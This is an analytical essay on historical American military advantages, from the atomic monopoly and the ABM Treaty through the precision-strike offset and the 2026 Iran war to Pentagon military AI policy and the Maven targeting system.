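General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three forecasts in three months. In September 1945 he expected a Soviet bomb in seven to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another powerful country would need five to twenty, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would need fifteen to twenty, and more likely twenty. Physicists tended to expect less. Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that it would take five. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the probable one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the news surprised almost everyone, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

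Groves was confident in the American monopoly partly because he secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Uranium seemed rare only because few people had looked for it, and governments found plenty once they searched. Groves, who had also overseen the building of the Pentagon, thought the hard part of making a bomb was the industry behind it, and the war had wrecked Soviet industry. Many of the physicists didn't know about the uranium monopoly, and they considered the Soviet scientists they had met before the war as able as themselves.

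Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since the uranium shortage and the damaged factories did slow the Soviet project. But Groves didn't account for Joseph Stalin's ability to neglect civilians, seize factories from Eastern Europe and search Central Asia for ore without facing unrest. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did. He even supported the publication in August 1945 of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Americans had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

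Not everyone with access to secrets misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and they thought the United States could not keep monopolising the raw materials. Groves probably erred because he relied on a single bottleneck and underestimated how hard a determined rival would work to get round it.

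### What the monopoly could not do

Until 1948 the United States had very few bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the air force had trouble assembling and delivering them. Planners could not choose targets well because they had no agents inside the Soviet Union and little idea where its atomic plants were. The Soviet army had 175 divisions after the war, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the European mainland. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun Western Europe in a general war.

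The armed forces also disagreed about how to use the bombs. In 1949 senior naval officers told Congress that the air force's plan to bomb the Soviet Union into defeat was immoral and would not work. They wanted aircraft carriers to launch smaller atomic strikes against invading armies. The dispute was also about money, since the navy wanted funds that were going to the air force.

The bomb also proved a poor bargaining tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a hard line with Moscow, but by the end of 1945 he saw that the monopoly was not helping him in negotiations and turned towards cooperation. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly may have discouraged him from invading Western Europe, but American military planners generally believed that he wanted to avoid a war anyway, so its deterrent effect is hard to judge.

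Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

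Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government never acted on such proposals. The public was tired of war, many officials thought a surprise attack contrary to American principles, and a strike on the plants would probably have started a general war that the United States was not ready to fight. Overconfident officials who expected to stay ahead for many years also felt little urgency. Good intelligence about the Soviet programme might have strengthened the case for attacking it, so the mistaken forecasts may have helped prevent a war.

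### The Baruch Plan

The United States also considered giving up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group of government consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the scheme collapsed.

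Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs at the end. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order, requiring every country to destroy its atomic weapons within three months, and left each government to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

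Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, secrecy about their research and secrecy about their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, partly because they could have guided an American attack. Stalin was also committed to building a bomb. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The plan's failure is weak evidence of American ambition, because a more generous offer would probably have failed too.

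### How the aims grew

After the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China, Truman ordered a review of American strategy in January 1950. A group led by Paul Nitze, a State Department official, delivered the result, NSC-68, in April. The group wrote that containment, the policy of stopping Soviet expansion by means short of war, would be a bluff unless the United States had "superior overall power", alone or with allies. They argued that a democracy needs more than a narrow margin over a dictatorship because democracies make decisions slowly and in public. This argument sets no obvious limit on the buildup, because the United States would remain a democracy however weak the Soviet Union became.

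The National Security Council's *NSC 68* called in its conclusions for a programme that went "beyond the solely defensive one" of countering the Soviet threat. It argued that the only sure victory would come from building up the strength of the non-communist countries and projecting it into the Soviet world until the Soviet system changed from within. This was a larger aim than protection, because a state can defend its territory without changing how its rival is governed.

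But the larger aim was older than the Soviet bomb. The drafters repeated goals Truman had approved in November 1948, during the monopoly, including a reduction of Soviet power and independence for the countries of Eastern Europe. In *NSC-68*, an edition of the main documents, Drew (1994) judges that the strategy was not a radical departure and that the new part was how to carry it out and pay for it. The secretary of defence had wanted to spend no more than $13.5 billion a year. Truman hesitated over the new plan, but after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 he approved a military buildup, and the defence budget for that fiscal year reached $48.2 billion.

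The drafters also wanted to persuade. Nitze spoke at the time of developing "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", although he later rejected the suggestion that NSC-68 was as much advocacy as strategy. NSC-68 compared military spending as a share of the economy, 13.8% for the Soviet Union against 6 to 7% for the United States, which made the Soviet effort look about twice as large. But by the drafters' own figures the American economy was nearly four times as large as the Soviet one, at $250 billion against $65 billion, so those shares come to roughly $16 billion for the United States and $9 billion for the Soviet Union. Dollar totals understate Soviet strength, since Soviet soldiers were cheap and the Soviet military used more steel than the American one, but the percentages alone were misleading.

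The drafters were more careful about atomic weapons. They expected the Soviet Union to have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, somewhat more than later estimates of about 5 and 150. They rejected preventive war because they thought bombing would probably not force a surrender and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also wrote that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to force the Soviets into agreements. But they expected that the United States could put more pressure on Moscow for a time if it got the hydrogen bomb first.

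### From monopoly to rough parity

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) | American warheads per Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 12 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,300 | 4 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 2 |

The American figures follow official records. The Soviet figures are outside estimates because Russia has released very little information (Kristensen and Norris, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, 2013). The American total peaked in 1967, according to NNSA, the US agency responsible for the warheads. The Soviet total passed the American total in the late 1970s.

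Fear of Soviet weapons explains the start of this growth better than its size. In the 1950s the United States added about 18,000 warheads while the Soviet Union added about 1,600. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, attributes the buildup to rivalry among the armed services, a belief that better technology would bring safety, and an idea of deterrence broad enough to justify any weapon. In 1956 and 1957 an army general told Congress that the army alone needed 151,000 warheads. The air force general in charge of the bombers wanted 10,000 long-range missiles of a single type. Norris considers all such numbers arbitrary. Although few armies have needed weapons on that scale, he perhaps gives too little weight to the Soviet army in Europe, which many of the smaller American weapons were meant to offset.

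The United States found its enormous nuclear lead hard to use. Late in 1950 China sent its army against American troops in Korea, although the United States had about 300 warheads and China had none. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight warheads for every Soviet one. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but President John F. Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is the best evidence that nuclear superiority brought results, but American naval strength around Cuba could explain the outcome equally well.

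By the late 1960s each side could have destroyed the other after absorbing a first strike, and the ratio of warheads mattered much less. Under Jervis's theory, an arms race should ease at this point, and the American total did fall. But from 1970 the United States put several warheads on each of its newer missiles, and the Soviet stockpile grew until the 1980s. These developments also give some support to Mearsheimer's expectation that great powers keep seeking an advantage.

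### Why a shield can look like a weapon

Once two countries can destroy each other, each depends on being able to retaliate. A missile defence can threaten that ability even if it could never stop a full attack. If a country has 1,000 warheads and an enemy's first strike would destroy 900 of them, an enemy that can also shoot down 90 would let only 10 through. The same defence would be almost useless if the country struck first, because 910 of its 1,000 warheads would get through. Missile defence is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first, so the other side has to worry about it even if its owner wants only to protect cities.

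To be sure of landing 100 warheads in retaliation despite the 90 interceptors, the threatened country could build another 900, of which 90 would survive. It could also hide its weapons better, for instance in submarines, so that 190 of the original 1,000 survived. Better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, including with AI, would weaken retaliation much as interceptors do.

The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It let each country defend two sites, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty banned nationwide defences and any system based at sea, in the air or in space. Defending a missile field was less alarming than defending the whole country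 because it protected the ability to retaliate and left most cities exposed. Each side could check the other's large radars and launch sites by satellite, so the treaty did not need the intrusive inspections that had made the Baruch Plan hard to accept.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after 30 years, arguing that it needed protection against small attacks by states such as North Korea and Iran. It then built a system of a few dozen long-range interceptors. Kristensen and Norris warned in 2013 that growing American defences in the Pacific could lead China to put several warheads on each missile. China soon began to do so, although it may also have wanted to match what other nuclear powers already had.

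Golden Dome reopens the issue on a larger scale. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for defences against major rivals as well as small states, including interceptors in space, which the 1972 treaty had banned. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised a working system in about three years, and Russia and China jointly called the plan destabilising. In September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, offered to observe the limits of New START for another year, but said Russia would watch American preparations to put interceptors in space. An American order in December called for prototype defences by 2028. New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

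Supporters of Golden Dome can fairly say that a limited shield would guard against an accidental launch or blackmail by a small state, and that Russia and China were already modernising their forces. But the planned strikes on missiles before launch match the first strike in the example above. China has more reason to worry than Russia, because its smaller force would leave fewer warheads after such a strike. Both countries have to decide on their forces years before they can find out whether the shield works well.

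### The five answers

1. **The threat.** Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, though Germany was never close to one. The Soviet threat was also real, especially to Western Europe, but officials sometimes presented it in a misleading way.
2. **The growth of aims.** The aims grew from beating Germany to the bomb to lasting superiority over the Soviet Union and a change in its system. Fear, rivalry among the armed services and an elastic idea of deterrence all contributed.
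3. **The lead.** The United States was alone for four years, and it still had about 12 warheads for every Soviet one in 1960.
4. **The rivals' response.** The Soviet Union copied the bomb, kept a large army and then built its own arsenal. The lead in numbers lasted almost 30 years, but it lost most of its value once the Soviet Union could retaliate, and it did not stop China from fighting American troops. It was not lasting dominance.
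5. **Control over others.** The buildup gave the United States little control over its rivals, and it was not imperial by the definition used here. Washington did help to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, but it relied on covert action and local allies, not on nuclear weapons.

### How far the case applies to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the atomic monopoly for lessons about technologies such as AI, note that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If they are right, the leader in AI has less reason to accept parity than the superpowers had in 1972. Other differences suggest that a lead in AI would not last as long. Companies develop most AI and sell much of it around the world, whereas governments owned the early bomb programmes and guarded them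 closely. Nuclear tests and large missiles are also easier to detect than new software, so a treaty limiting military AI would be harder to enforce than the ABM Treaty was.

Much of today's military AI, such as targeting software and small drones, strengthens conventional forces instead of threatening a rival with destruction. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States and was still fairly safe from attack, but a country with far fewer drones than its enemy can lose soldiers and territory every day. The nuclear buildup is also only one case, and it could have gone differently if a few people had made other decisions in 1948 or 1962.

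## The American lead in precision weapons, 1970s to 2026

Once the Soviet Union could retaliate after any nuclear attack, American warheads no longer made up for the size of the Soviet army. By the mid-1970s, William Perry wrote in a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, the Soviets had parity in nuclear weapons and about a threefold advantage in conventional ones. Perry ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981 and later became secretary of defence. In the speech published as *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997), he recalled the fear that Soviet tanks would pour into West Germany through the Fulda Gap, a lowland corridor near the border. He saw no way to enlarge NATO's armies enough to match the Soviet army, so the Pentagon tried to offset its size with better technology.

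### Accuracy in place of numbers

American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam for years without bringing it down. In May 1972 they succeeded in one raid with laser-guided bombs. If an unguided bomb had a 5% chance of destroying a bridge, an air force would need 45 of them to be 90% sure of success, because the chance that all 45 fail is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. If a guided bomb had an 80% chance, two would give a 96% chance. Guided bombs can therefore cost many times as much each and still be cheaper overall, and far fewer crews have to fly past the enemy's defences.

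What Perry called the "reconnaissance strike force" combined guided weapons with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, and a network of sensors to find targets. A radar aircraft or satellite would spot a tank column far behind the front, a command post would work out where it was heading, and an aircraft or missile would attack it before it reached the fighting. The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours made this work more urgent. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the performance of guided weapons and air defences in that war frightened American planners, even though their ally Israel had won.

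Officials had good reasons to call the programme defensive. They designed it to stop an invasion, and without it NATO might have had to use nuclear weapons first. War on the Rocks describes its larger aim as making Soviet planners doubt their own capabilities. In an interview with the former Pentagon official Robert Work, Manea (2018) quotes Perry calling the offset part of a "holding strategy", which checked Soviet expansion until the Soviet system collapsed from its own contradictions. This goal was more modest than NSC-68's proposal to change the system by outside pressure.

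But a force that can destroy an army far behind the front can also prepare the way for an attack. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that the new conventional weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in effectiveness. The threefold Soviet advantage may have made NATO look weaker than it was. Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly in Central Europe, because the terrain favored the defenders and the ratio of effective forces was much closer to even than the ratio of tanks.

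### Three wars without a Soviet threat

The offset force never fought the Soviet army. Its first large test came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when Soviet power was already fading.

| War | Length | Forces on the American side | Their deaths | Guided share of bombs and missiles from aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | Six weeks, with a ground offensive of 100 hours | About 540,000 Americans and over 200,000 allies | 148 Americans in combat | About 8% |
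| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 days, from the air only | About 1,000 NATO aircraft by the end | None in combat | About a third |
| Iraq, 2003 | Three weeks to the capture of Baghdad | About 130,000 American and 45,000 British troops | About 140 Americans and 33 Britons by 1 May, from all causes | About two-thirds |

Perry noted that Iraq in 1991 had roughly equal numbers and mostly Soviet equipment. The technology had been meant to offset an enemy's superior numbers in Europe, but against an equal force it brought a quick victory with few American casualties. Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further, writing in a book quoted by War on the Rocks that systems from the late 1970s and the 1980s had made victory "inevitable". The political scientist Stephen Biddle disagreed, arguing that the new weapons did so much damage because the Iraqis made basic mistakes,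 such as digging in badly and failing to post guards. Both explanations fit the result, so the war is a poor guide to how the weapons would have worked against a skilled army.

NATO bombed Serbia until it withdrew its forces from Kosovo, where they were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombing. Serbian gunners shot down a stealth fighter with a missile system designed in the 1950s, and much of the Serbian army survived. Serbia probably gave in partly because Russia stopped supporting it.

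The American lead peaked with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which also exposed its limits. American and British forces destroyed Saddam Hussein's regime with fewer than a quarter of the troops used in the 1991 Gulf War. But the occupiers then faced insurgents who hid among civilians and used roadside bombs, and precise weapons were of little use when soldiers did not know whom to aim at. About 4,500 American military personnel had died by the time American forces left in 2011, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians also died in the violence.

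### Expansion or the upkeep of an order

When the Soviet threat receded, the United States cut its active forces from about 2.1 million people in 1989 to 1.4 million in 1999, but its aims kept growing. Perry said in 1997 that the Pentagon no longer spoke of an offset strategy, because it now faced Iraq, Iran or North Korea with about equal numbers. "We call it 'force dominance'," he said, and he expected it to guide Pentagon planning for years. In a draft that leaked in 1992, Pentagon planners had already made it their first objective to prevent the rise of another rival on the Soviet scale. They softened the wording after an outcry, but in 2002 President George W. Bush's administration wrote in its national security strategy that American forces should be strong enough to dissuade others from trying to match them.

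Perry's account suggests that the United States expanded its aims because its precision weapons had succeeded. The Pentagon saw what they had done to Iraq and built its plans around them. The Soviet collapse had also removed the main danger of intervening abroad, which was a wider war with a nuclear power. Washington had sent troops to other countries long before it had precision weapons, so its lead in them probably made such decisions easier without being their main cause.

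The historian Andrew Bacevich described the result as an American empire, in which Washington used military supremacy to keep the world open to its trade and values. The political scientist John Ikenberry saw an order that many states joined willingly, because American power came with alliances and institutions that gave them a voice. Each account fits some of the cases. In 1991 the United States had the approval of the UN Security Council, restored Kuwait's government and left Saddam Hussein in power. In 1999 it acted with 18 allies but without UN approval, to stop the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians. In 2003 it overthrew Iraq's government, citing weapons that Iraq did not have, and an American administrator then governed the country for more than a year. Ikenberry had warned in 2002 against the "imperial ambition" of the Bush strategy, so the invasion is hard to defend as a way of maintaining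 the order he admired.

### Why rivals took so long

The lead lasted because a rival needed satellites, secure communications, tanker aircraft, stealthy bombers and staff who could plan hundreds of attacks a day, as well as the weapons themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the Americans themselves took about 20 years to get the full benefit. They also trained their crews against realistic opponents, and few other countries could afford the flying hours to do the same.

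Precision guidance became cheap. A kit that turns an ordinary bomb into an accurate one now costs about $66,000, according to *Last Rounds?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. But an aircraft has to fly fairly close to its target to drop such a bomb, and the missile that delivers the same explosive from a safe distance costs $2.6 million. The United States could use the cheaper weapons because it had first destroyed the enemy's air defences, which a poorer state could not do.

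The other reason was that the United States had no strong rival. In the 1990s Russia could barely pay its soldiers and China was still poor, so neither could afford a full response. Waltz expected other powers to balance against the United States, and over time China did. Its officers studied the Gulf War closely. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no good way to threaten them.

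China then built large numbers of accurate missiles that could hit the airfields and ships from which American aircraft operate. This cost less than matching the American air force. CSIS estimates that China now has thousands of missiles that threaten American and allied forces in the region, along with strong air defences. According to Fiammenghi's curve, other states should accept a lead as large as the American one, but China worked to counter that lead even at its peak. By the 2010s, China's missiles had made an American victory near Taiwan much less certain, although they did not give China the same reach in other parts of the world.

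### The third offset

In 2014 the secretary of defence, Chuck Hagel, began what officials called the third offset strategy. The first was the reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second was Perry's. The third was meant to restore the American lead over China and Russia with robotics and AI. The Hoover Institution notes that Hagel's successor, Ash Carter, put billions of dollars into it.

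Perry said in 1997 that the Pentagon had once created the technology it needed, but that much of what it needed next was advancing in the commercial market, which he presented as a challenge for American buyers. Rivals can also buy from commercial markets or copy the products sold there, and companies in China became some of the largest suppliers. The Pentagon also struggled to get the new equipment to its own units. Its Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems but produced hundreds, according to Paul Scharre, who worked at the Pentagon before joining the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

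### Scharre's case that the lead is over

In the Foreign Affairs essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Scharre argues that the United States has no clear advantage in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. Cheap drones need no special technology, and China dominates the hobby market from which small military drones developed. American industry is used to making small numbers of very advanced weapons. Scharre says the US Army is buying 50,000 drones, while Ukraine makes about four million a year.

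He argues that Chinese AI companies stay within months of the best American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. He also argues that armed forces take longer to adopt a new model than rivals take to obtain something similar. He thinks that measures such as keeping the strongest models private might stretch a three-month lead to 18 months. This would give the military more time to adapt but not lasting superiority. He adds that in Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart.

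That average shows that most wars are between near equals, but it does not rule out a large lead. A bigger problem for Scharre's argument is that the precision lead, too, depended more on linking systems and training people than on secret technology. He expects drone swarms to need new forms of command, which armed forces may find as hard to copy as the reconnaissance strike force. The United States might then gain a long lead in using drones even if everyone can buy them. Scharre thinks the United States can remain the leading military power if it adapts, but sees the services' habits as a major obstacle. The navy, for example, turned its planned carrier-based combat drone into a tanker that refuels crewed fighters.

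### Iran's strikes on American bases

Scharre's main evidence is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the 39 days before a ceasefire, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, with AI helping to choose targets. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including an early-warning aircraft worth $300 million, and killed seven Americans. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

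Fighting later resumed, and the damage grew. An Associated Press analysis, published by ABC News as *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), found that more than 115 strikes by Iran or its allies had damaged 26 sites with American equipment by the end of August. Iran hit radars first, to make later attacks harder to stop. One of these radars cost about half a billion dollars and was among only 13 of its type in the US Army, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*, a fuller version of the same analysis. Two regional officials said that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Persian Gulf. The bases had never been perfectly safe, since an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991, but Iraq could not keep up damaging attacks on them for months.

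The Pentagon disputes this. Its spokesman said that American bases were well protected and the military was "stronger than ever". Park's July analysis for CSIS, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judged the air defence largely successful and found that Iran's attacks had not reduced American operations. Seven deaths in 39 days is also very few for a war on this scale. The United States still had an enormous lead over Iran in open battle, but its forces could no longer operate from bases beyond Iran's reach.

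### What it costs to stop a drone

Scharre puts the cost of a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million and that of an Iranian Shahed drone at $35,000, or possibly as little as $7,000, so the missile costs between 114 and 571 times as much as the drone. But CSIS says American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. American forces more often used guns mounted on helicopters and jets, or air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million, still about 29 times as much as a $35,000 drone. New interceptor drones at about $15,000 would cost less than a $35,000 Shahed but about twice as much as a $7,000 one.

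The value of what the defender is protecting also matters. If a drone has a 10% chance of destroying a $500 million radar, the expected loss is $50 million, so it makes sense to fire a $4 million missile to stop it. But a defender who makes this choice every time can still run out of missiles. According to CSIS estimates reported in Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days. At $3.9 million each, the interceptors used cost $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion.

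By late July fewer than 1,000 Patriots remained, according to CSIS estimates in Army Times (2026). The army had just signed a contract for more, worth up to $58.6 billion and running until 2032. The true numbers are secret, and officials gave The New York Times a higher one. In December Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Egyptian report on that newspaper's findings, put the stock at under 1,700, with more than 1,500 used. On either estimate, rebuilding the stock will take years. Mark Cancian, who made the CSIS estimates with Park, traced the shortage to an American assumption after 1991 that future wars would be short and regional, PBS News reported. The easy victories of the 1990s may have encouraged that assumption.

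Iran's launches fell sharply too. It fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, and CSIS says that after a week its drone launches were down 83% and its missile launches 90%. Much of the decline must have come from American and Israeli bombing, but Iran was probably also saving missiles. In November, American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran still had up to 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to iefimerida's Greek news report *Κάτι συμβαίνει στη Μ. Ανατολή*.

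### Replies to Scharre

*The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), published before the Iran war, argues that the United States is keeping its technological edge but losing the ability to field advanced weapons quickly and in large numbers. Scharre makes a similar point about drones, but he expects money and factories to do less to restore the lead than *The Arsenal of Democracy* implies.

Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, is more optimistic. According to Semafor, he argued in the same issue of Foreign Affairs that China cannot conquer Taiwan and that military technology now favours the island and the United States. Heath (2026), in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, also thinks that analysts seriously overstate China's ability to outfight American forces. Both could be right without Scharre being wrong. Cheap missiles and drones make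 it harder for China to cross the Taiwan Strait, but also for the United States to operate near Iran. If these weapons mostly help the defender, neither power will dominate the other's region.

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues instead that the war was another failure of strategic air power, even with help from AI. If so, the failure to force Iran to give in is little evidence of whether the American lead has shrunk. The occupation of Iraq supports this view, since the United States failed to get what it wanted there when its lead was greatest.

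*خسارة حرب المستقبل* (2026), the Arabic version of Scharre's essay, includes a more basic objection. Its translator writes in a preface that Scharre speaks from inside the American security establishment and treats military superiority as a legitimate end in itself, which only needs to be maintained and renewed. This is a fair description of the essay, in which Scharre writes much more about how to keep an edge than about what it is for. In 1977, Perry could explain what the edge was for by pointing to Soviet tanks in Germany.

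### The five answers

1. **The threat.** Soviet forces in Europe were a real threat, although counts of tanks exaggerated their advantage. The threat had disappeared by the end of 1991.
2. **The growth of aims.** The aim grew from holding off a larger army to dominating regional opponents and discouraging any new rival. Easy victory in 1991 and the end of Soviet opposition were the main causes.
3. **The lead.** It was very large. For about 20 years no other state could find and destroy targets on anything like the same scale, and the United States defeated Iraq's army twice with few losses.
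4. **The rivals' response.** China built missiles to threaten American bases and ships, and Iran later did the same with cheaper missiles and drones. From 1991 until some time in the 2010s the lead comes closest of the historical cases to lasting dominance, because it survived more than ten years of Chinese efforts and no major power challenged American forces directly. Nuclear weapons and a lack of reasons to fight may also explain that restraint. The lead did not defeat insurgents.
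5. **Control over others.** The United States used the lead to force Serbia out of Kosovo and to overthrow and replace Iraq's government. The occupation of Iraq makes this an imperial buildup by the definition used here, although the programme began as a defensive one and the war of 1991 reversed another state's conquest.

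## The United States: from Project Maven to "military AI dominance"

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, was one of the main planners of the third offset. On 26 April 2017 he signed a memo that set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large attempt to use modern AI. Nine years later Pentagon leaders were writing about "military AI dominance", and the US military was using software that grew out of Maven to help choose targets in a war with Iran.

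### The stated aims, 2017 to 2026

In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work wrote that the military needed AI "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, so the new team's first, much smaller job was to build software that picked out objects in the footage, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and analysts were soon using its software against ISIS.

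The Department of Defense published a summary of its first AI strategy in February 2019. The department warned that Chinese and Russian investments would "erode our technological and operational advantages". It wanted the United States to keep its strategic position, win future wars and protect a "free and open international order". It also promised ethical principles, better ways of testing AI, and tools that would "empower, not replace" soldiers. It planned to share its safety procedures with other countries, which is consistent with worrying about accidents and misunderstandings as well as defeat.

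Replicator, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, had the narrowest purpose. She wanted it to help deter an invasion of Taiwan by offsetting China's advantage in "mass: more ships, more missiles, more people" (The Japan Times, 2023). The Pentagon planned to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months.

Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 has no such limits (Department of War, 2026). He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to win a race he expected to last "for the foreseeable future". He ordered staff to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any non-statutory requirement, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". On safety, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks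 of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means making a system do what its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, but he seems to have used it in this sense and accepted that some systems would reach troops before anyone was sure how they would behave. He could conceivably have meant agreement among Pentagon offices instead.

| Document | Threat | Aim | Safeguards | End point |
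|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven memo, 2017 | ISIS first, then unnamed "adversaries and competitors" | Keep existing advantages | Legal and military officials oversee the team | 90-day stages, but no end to the wider effort |
| First AI strategy, 2019 | China and Russia | Keep the American position, win wars, protect the international order | Ethical principles, testing, shared safety procedures | None |
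| Replicator, 2023 | China's larger numbers | Offset those numbers | Existing rules requiring human judgement over the use of force | Thousands of drones by August 2025 |
| Hegseth's memo, 2026 | Unnamed adversaries | "Military AI Dominance" | Mainly the law itself | None |

The United States already wanted to stay ahead in 2017, so Hegseth's aim was less new than his language. The change in safeguards is larger. Officials in 2019 treated testing as part of building good AI, whereas Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He also named no rival country, although a classified annex may do so. Without a named rival, it is hard to say how far ahead would be enough.

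Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) object in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that he measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, with little regard for whether it works. That is slightly unfair, since he also asked for measures of "mission impact". Their historical warning is stronger. Contractors claimed after the 1991 Gulf War that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but government auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed.

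### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built, now does far more than sort drone video. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, describe its sources and functions. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Collection.** Satellites, drones, radars and infrared sensors supply images and signals. The military adds phone location data and social media posts, and buys some of its data from commercial brokers.
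2. **Combination.** The software brings these sources together, so that a radar signal and a photograph of the same truck can appear at the same point on a map.
3. **Detection.** Computer-vision programs, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, mark people, vehicles and weapons and follow them from one image to the next.
4. **Proposal.** Operators pick possible targets from what the software has marked. Palantir's tools then help them to decide which forces and weapons to use, and in what order.
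5. **Decision.** A commander approves or rejects the strike, and a crew carries it out.

The military later added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to this process. According to the Brennan Center, the military used it to analyze targets faster, produce other kinds of intelligence and simulate battles.

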